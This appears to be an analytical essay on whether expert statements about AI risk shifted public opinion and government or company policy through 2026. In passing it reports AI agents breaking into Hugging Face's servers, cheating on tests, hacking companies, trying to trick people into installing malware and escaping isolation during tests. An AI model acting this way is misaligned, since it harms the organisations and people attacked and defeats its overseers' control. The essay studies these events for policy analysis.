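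The messenger may matter as well as the subject. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. In late July 2026, the consultancy used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, it replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and both groups became more willing to take the danger seriously.

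Events seemed to persuade people more than famous names did, but the two rounds differed in other ways. The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber. The consultancy did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it gave no figures for the size of the change. The famous names it tested were company executives, whom many people distrust, rather than scientists such as Hinton.

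Most participants in these groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before they came, even though it had been public for weeks, and many were horrified to learn of it. If the rest of the country was similarly unaware, the attack may have done less to raise concern in the September polls than its news coverage suggests, but the groups were too small to settle that. Participants also supported all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which is consistent with the gap in Quinnipiac's figures.

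Wilson came a little closer to testing a statement with named signers. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and the rest were recruited online. One text described experts' concerns, including the Pause letter and some of its well-known signers. Across all four texts, 79 per cent of readers said they had become more concerned. A story about a gradual loss of control had the highest average effect and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals had the lowest, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The study had no neutral text for comparison, and asking people whether a text has just changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

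Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some people read the CAIS sentence alone, some read it with its signers' names, and some read neither. Such an experiment would settle whether the statement changes opinion, and comparing the first two groups would show what the names add. A fourth group could read the Superintelligence Statement with the same names, to test whether adding a demand makes a warning more or less persuasive. The researchers would also need to survey everyone again a month later, because laws can take a year to pass and a short-lived change in opinion would do little to help.

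Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, each group needs about

*n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²*

people. An effect of 0.1 would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. With about 25 people per text, Wilson could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.8 between two of them, which would be enormous for a few minutes' reading.

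### An evening at Harvard

Arguments may change opinions that a one-sentence statement can't. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the about 180 people attending, 89 filled in the same anonymous survey before and after.

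The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The survey told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unhindered, which may have raised both averages. Agreement with the CAIS sentence had far less room to rise, going from 93 to 96 per cent, a net gain of about two people, but strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

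People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised theirs and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to use the counterarguments, though this is based on only two people.

The study can't show how the talk would affect the public. The audience had chosen to hear about extinction, and its estimate of the danger was already ten times that of the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey. There was no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the survey twice or from hearing any talk at all. Some people may also have felt they were supposed to give a higher number. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the talk annoyed some of them and they left early, the matched results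 would overstate its effect. Both researchers had taken part in the event.

Even if the whole change was real, it came from an hour of explanation and argument. The CAIS statement takes about ten seconds to read and leaves out that explanation.

### What climate research suggests

Researchers have tested messages about expert agreement far more thoroughly on climate change than on AI. The best-known account of how these messages work is the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out in 2015. In this model, telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe that humans are the cause and to worry about climate change. Belief and worry then increase their support for action.

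The effect can shrink at each step. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by half a standard deviation, belief rises by a fifth as much, and support for action rises by half as much as belief. Support would rise by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.05 standard deviations. The later steps are harder to prove than the first. Researchers can randomly choose who sees the message, but not who comes to believe that experts agree, so people who changed their estimate may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

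Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested such messages on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The last column below gives their results in the measure that Rethink Priorities used for worry, which is the chance that a random person who saw the message would score higher than a random person who did not. The conversion assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

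| What the message was meant to change | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief in human-caused climate change | Up to about 0.1 | Up to 53% |
| Worry about climate change | About 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | About 50% |

The message clearly taught people what scientists think, but it changed their own beliefs about climate only slightly, and by itself it did not make them want more done. Americans' worry about AI, at 52 per cent, shifted by a similarly small amount between April and June 2023.

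Some of this probably applies to AI. CAIS also wanted to correct a mistaken idea of how many experts were worried, and a short statement signed by eminent people suits that purpose. The climate message worked better on people who had not heard it before, so an expert warning about AI may have had more effect in 2023, when it was new to most people, than it would now. The climate message also worked better on right-leaning people, who were more often mistaken about the consensus. Engagious found the opposite with AI executives, but people may respond differently to them than to climate scientists because executives have products to sell.

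*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that apply the gateway belief model to AI. Messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research and people's willingness to raise awareness of it. They did so only indirectly, by raising perceived consensus, which encouraged favourable beliefs and hope. The messages were about AI's benefits, and people may respond differently when experts agree on a danger.

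The CAIS sentence also expresses a judgement about priorities, whereas the 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on a fact. Većkalov and colleagues tested a second message that added a similar judgement, that climate scientists also consider climate change a crisis, and it worked no better than the message with the fact alone.

The largest difference is that climate researchers can report a figure for expert agreement, while CAIS has only a list of signatories. An honest consensus message about AI would have to draw on surveys such as the one by AI Impacts, and might say that about half of the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or more. That would alarm someone who had assumed that experts regard the danger as science fiction, but it might reassure someone who had seen only the headlines about the CAIS statement and supposed that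 nearly all experts expect a catastrophe.

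## Whether statements change what governments and companies do

A warning can influence officials without changing public opinion first, since ministers and company heads read open letters too. But people who say that a letter had an impact may mean different things. A politician may have quoted it. The subject may have reached an agenda, meaning that officials gave it a meeting, staff or money. A government may have decided differently than it otherwise would have, for example by adding a clause to a bill. Or conduct may have changed, as when a laboratory delays training its next model.

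A government or company can cite a statement, make a promise in response to it, or change what it does because of it, and any of these can happen without the others. A minister can quote a warning to support a policy she chose months earlier. A company can promise to be careful and then carry on as before. A chief executive can change a training plan because of a letter and never mention the letter in public.

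### Telling influence from coincidence

Timing is the easiest thing to check, but it is better at ruling out influence than establishing it. A decision can't have resulted from a letter published the next day, unless the officials had seen a draft. In a year full of AI news, though, almost every decision comes soon after some letter, so the order of events is weak evidence that the letter had an effect.

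The explanations that officials and companies sometimes give for their actions are useful but biased, because politicians like to cite experts who agree with them and companies like to present a concession as their own idea. Documents that cite the statement can be better evidence, depending on when officials wrote them. A press release shows how a government justifies a decision it has already made. It would be much stronger evidence if an official gave the statement as a reason in a memo written before the decision, but governments often keep such memos secret for decades.

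The hardest check is whether something else explains the decision as well. Suppose that a government had a 60 per cent chance of calling a summit without a statement and a 75 per cent chance with it, and that the statement could only help. If the government then calls the summit, the chance that the statement made the difference is

*(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.75 = 20%*,

where *p₁* is the chance with the statement and *p₀* the chance without it. In 100 such years, the statement would be followed by 75 summits, and 60 of them would have happened anyway. Now suppose that the government had only a 2 per cent chance of banning a technology, and that a statement raised this to 8 per cent. The statement adds fewer percentage points, but if the ban comes, it made the difference with a probability of 75 per cent. Influence is therefore easiest to show where officials did something they would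 hardly have done otherwise.

### The CAIS statement and the Bletchley summit

The day after the CAIS statement was released, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded on Twitter that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He added that he had stressed the need for guardrails to AI companies the week before and had raised the subject at the G7, so by his own account his interest predated the statement.

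Other evidence supports Sunak. In April 2023 his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the official account lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. That week Altman and two OpenAI colleagues also published a proposal for an international body to reduce "existential risk", according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that they wanted its rules to cover only systems more powerful than any technology yet created. When the three company heads signed the CAIS statement six days after the meeting, Sunak can't have learned much from their signatures that he hadn't already heard from them in person.

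On 7 June, eight days after the statement, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. The announcement mentioned the previous week's warning from leading experts that AI might endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear war, along with the G7 and the Downing Street meeting. But the government wrote the announcement to justify a decision it had already made. Eight days is very little time to think of a summit and discuss it with allies, though it is long enough for the statement to have overcome some last hesitation or made an existing plan easier to defend.

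The idea of a summit was also older than the statement. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act had asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Joe Biden to convene one. They were responding to the Pause letter, which had demanded a pause rather than a summit. They shared some of the letter's concerns but found parts of it alarmist.

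ChatGPT was probably the most important cause of the summit. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and within months heads of government were discussing AI. The summit is hard to imagine without ChatGPT but fairly easy to imagine without the CAIS statement, so *p₀* in the formula was already high.

The statement may have had more influence on what the summit was about. The British government chose to focus on the dangers of the most capable models, though the two days could have gone to jobs, copyright or biased algorithms. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak read out the CAIS sentence in full. He then told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk, since some experts thought it would never happen. In the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He could cite the statement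 as a reason to take the subject seriously and still reject a law without contradicting it, because it named no policy.

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction. This was an achievement for those who wanted the danger on the agenda, and the CAIS statement probably contributed to it. However, none of the 28 governments committed to restricting what companies could build.

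Von der Leyen quoted the sentence too, in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. She also offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models, which would, if anything, speed up AI development. The EU was already writing rules for large AI models, and two parliamentary committees had voted for such rules on 11 May, before the CAIS statement was published. Her quotation is therefore evidence that the statement had become respectable, but it doesn't show that the statement changed the law.

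The evidence that statements change what governments and companies do is even weaker. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to test their models for security risks before releasing them. But the White House had summoned the heads of several of these companies on 4 May and had been pressing them for such commitments, so the promises may not have been a response to public statements.

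### Two older letters and two about the bomb

The mildest AI letter has perhaps the clearest practical result. In January 2015, within days of FLI's letter on research priorities, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended. FLI divided much of it among 37 projects that summer. Musk was a signer and an adviser to FLI, so he already belonged to the campaign he was funding. The letter may have done more to encourage researchers to apply for the money than to persuade him to give it.

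The Pause letter failed to get its pause, and one of the people it was meant for has explained why. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) links to the letter and writes that slowing AI "made little sense back then". He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Three years later he supported slowing down because the models had changed. His account may be self-serving, since a pause in 2023 would have hurt his young company, but it is unusually direct evidence that a demand reached a decision-maker and didn't persuade him.

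Two statements on nuclear weapons are sometimes used to show that a general warning works better than a demand, but they differed in other ways that could explain their results. On 17 July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition was secret and had three weeks to change a decision that was nearly final. The army officers who handled it delayed it until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto warning that nuclear war might put an end to the human race. This warning was public and had years to take effect. It led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with 22 scientists and gave American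 and Soviet experts a way to talk about arms control while their governments negotiated the test ban of 1963. The manifesto also made requests. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, which they largely ignored, and invited scientists to meet, which they could do themselves once the Canadian-born industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay.

### From a priority to a prohibition

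Campaigners can use a short statement as a premise for demands that its signers never made. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, tells visitors to its website that "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and that a prohibition can prevent this (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*). The first claim follows the headline of CAIS's press release rather than the sentence people signed.

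To get from the CAIS statement to a prohibition, a reader also has to accept that the danger comes mainly from superintelligence, that nobody will find a way to control it in time, and that governments could enforce a ban. ControlAI argues for the first two, and many CAIS signers would agree with them. But Altman signed the statement while running a company that was trying to build superintelligence. ControlAI doesn't claim that the signers support its proposed ban, though a hurried reader might easily assume they do.

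ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and reports that more than 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign. The text it first asked them to sign was much milder than a ban. It opened by recalling, almost in the words of the CAIS statement, that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. It then called on the government to introduce its promised binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign this and still want British companies to build superintelligence under a strict licence. The CAIS signers endorsed a priority and the lawmakers endorsed regulation, so neither list of names is evidence of support for a ban.

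It took more than the CAIS sentence to get the lawmakers to sign. Since November 2024, ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. It attributes its support in Parliament partly to thousands of messages from constituents, and it claims that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or its risks. If that is right, 18 months of headlines about extinction had left most lawmakers uninformed, and personal meetings were needed to change that. The CAIS statement probably helped in those meetings, because campaigners who can cite Hinton and Hassabis have less need to prove that the danger is worth discussing.

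This follows the sequence that defenders of short statements describe, but the results so far are limited. The 125 supporters are fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament. They include Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI at the time of Bletchley and is now out of office. Labour had promised binding rules in its June 2024 manifesto, before ControlAI began its briefings, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill to introduce them.

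### Pacing the Frontier and the events around it

Pacing the Frontier is harder to assess because it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement and the disclosure would both make officials worry about the speed of AI development. The table shows what happened afterwards, up to the beginning of December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Link to the letter | Do the incidents explain it as well? |
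|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | Came before it | – |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish Pacing the Frontier | – | Partly |
| By 29 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the letter | Direct | Partly |
| 4 August | A U.S. congressman supports the letter and calls for mandatory rules | Direct | Yes; he cites both |
| 3 September | State legislators ask AI laboratories for a pacing framework | Shared phrase only | Yes |
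| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Altman agrees | Amodei links to the letter's website | Yes; Amodei gives the attack as a reason |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | None known | Yes |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree on an AI incident hotline and a dialogue | None known | Partly |
| 26 September | Trump rejects putting brakes on AI | None known | No |
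| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign the White House accord | None known | Yes |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and proposes a law | Shared phrase | Partly; Amodei denies that an incident caused the delay |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Builds on an essay by a signer | Partly |

The company endorsements are less impressive than they look, because the letter gave OpenAI and Anthropic an occasion to say the same thing in the same week but didn't convert either of them. OpenAI had helped with the wording of the letter. Anthropic explained its support by pointing to its own earlier research, published on 4 June as *When AI builds itself*, in which it warned that people might lose control of AI systems capable of building their successors. Axios called Anthropic the first leading laboratory to ask explicitly for a globally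 coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI had considered something similar even earlier. In May 2023 its leaders suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew, as Antena 3 reported.

The U.S. government had also begun to intervene before anyone asked it to build tools for pacing. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Officials were reacting to what the models could do and didn't need a letter from employees to notice the issue, though a letter might have influenced what they did next. Altman said on 29 July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, but he didn't say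 whether they had agreed.

The most direct response from Congress came from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) cites models that had "indiscriminately hacked real-world organizations" as the reason AI needs mandatory rules, and continues, "That's why I support" the letter. The signers had asked for tools, but he went further and called for binding rules for national security, infrastructure and biological risks. His statement shows that at least one member of Congress quoted the letter within a week, but not that he changed a vote or a bill because of it.

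A month later five state legislators, the main sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on the AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, with independent verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They cited agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They also wrote of initiatives to "pace the frontier", wording that may have come from the employees' letter, although they never mentioned the letter. They asked the employees' own companies to act because government was too slow, whereas the employees had asked the government to act because no company could slow down alone.

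### September in Washington and San Francisco

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei linked the words "pacing the frontier" to the letter's website. He said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He didn't cite the letter as a reason. He had already signed it, so he doesn't count as someone it persuaded. At most, it made his position easier to announce, because hundreds of his own employees had publicly asked for the option to slow down.

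The essay had a faster and more specific effect than the letter. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and asked governments to require it of other companies. Altman replied that day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). OpenAI had made no such promise before. Altman also said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, so some commitment may have been coming anyway. Still, this is the best evidence in the sequence that a text changed a decision. The essay contained a concrete request, and Amodei had accepted the burden himself before asking a competitor to do so.

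Altman later wrote that companies needn't wait for legislation to start reassuring the public. He said the clearest thing OpenAI needed from government was help with international coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. The employees had made a similar request in July. He also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a documented argument that a piece of work is safe enough to go ahead, before large training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

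OpenAI's other changes of conduct seem to follow from the attack. Its agents had broken into another firm's servers, which was reason enough to fix its test environments without an open letter. Axios reported in July that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, again for safety and security work.

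The response from the White House was mixed. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on AI incidents. This is the closest the government came to the international effort the employees had asked for. The channel lets the two governments talk after an accident, but it does not slow development or verify that anyone has slowed. The next day, according to CBS News, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He has argued for lighter rules because China might otherwise catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The employees had described the same competitive pressure as a reason for governments to act together.

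The letter didn't ask for a slowdown, so Trump's remark doesn't reject it, but he didn't announce any research into pacing. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary and deals with how carefully companies work rather than how fast. The incidents, Amodei's essay and the companies' wish to avoid stricter laws would each explain the accord at least as well as the July letter does.

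Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. The bill they introduced in September would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. FLI's Superintelligence Statement had called for a similar ban eleven months earlier, and it may have made such a bill easier to imagine. But when Sanders argued for the measures again in November, he cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams. One scientist's estimate may therefore have helped the bill as much as any list of signers.

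Common Dreams also describes responses to a post in which Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. Wang asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" but did not specify them. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, asked how many more such warnings Congress needed and called for a pause and a ban. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to make it do so. Ansari used a warning that named no policy to argue for her own, which is what defenders of short statements hope for, while Fithian saw a company leader avoiding any commitment. Both could be right, since Ansari could not bind Meta by herself.

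### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This changed what the company did, and it would be the most important result of the employees' letter if the letter had directly caused it.

Amodei gives other reasons for the delay, saying he wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He also denied that any security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That rules out a new breach at Anthropic as the immediate trigger, but the Hugging Face attack could still be a deeper cause, since he had written in September that every company should act as if the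 attack had happened to it.

Anthropic was also under other pressures. CAIS had published the MisAnthropic Statement only twelve days earlier, and a visible delay would be a good answer to its charge of recklessness. But training was due to start in November, so Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before the statement was published. METR had just published its finding that the company's development had sped up. Control of Congress was also about to change, and Lotz noted that calls for new restrictions were growing. An internal Anthropic document showing the date of the decision would help to separate these explanations.

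The size of the change is also open to dispute. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for some of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If METR is right that Anthropic now works about twice as fast as a year ago, a year with six weeks of complete standstill would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though they could have risen for other reasons.

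Amodei's proposals for a law go well beyond the letter. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to help build later ones, whereas Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days, according to InfoCom. This gap illustrates the July letter's argument, since a company that waited 90 days alone would give its competitors a three-month advantage. But Amodei had planned for tougher rules before the letter. In June he explained that Anthropic first supported laws that required only openness about safety, and that evidence gathered under those laws could be used to design more precise ones as the risks became clearer. Congress may not adopt his proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they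 had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would loosen as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting by proving that they can monitor what a model is doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a common yardstick alongside other tests. Altman admitted that this was only "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot, as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

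The employees had written in July that the world lacked the technical tools to pace AI, and an agreed measure of progress would be one such tool. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July letter. Signing may have encouraged him to work out how pacing could be done, but it is at least as likely that he signed the letter and wrote the essay because he already held the same opinion. OpenAI gave a more practical reason for wanting common standards, saying that its own pause in September had made it lose ground to competitors.

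The companies have begun to design tools for pacing themselves, and the government has opened a channel to China, but nobody has yet combined the two. None of these steps is the effort that the employees asked the U.S. government to support.

### Replies to the October scientists

The scientists' letter of October 2026 got fewer official replies, but those replies were easier to interpret. A University of Toronto professor said that incidents in which models broke out of isolation during tests had directly prompted the letter, according to iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*.

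Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides enough protection. This is close to a refusal, but the scientists can argue with it. A European law can require companies in its market to report incidents, but it can't set up the international body they wanted, which would also cover tests in California or Beijing. Von der Leyen could quote the CAIS statement in 2023 without taking such a position.

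Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international council on technological stability at about the same time. The council sounds similar to the body the scientists wanted, but iXBT reports that his discussions ran in parallel with the letter, which is not evidence that he was responding to it.

UA.News reported that Anthropic has moved the training of its sensitive models to isolated groups of computers. Anthropic says the purpose is to stop outsiders from stealing the weights. The scientists had also asked for isolation, but to stop models from getting out. A system built to prevent theft may not be enough for that, so the move is not clearly a success for them.
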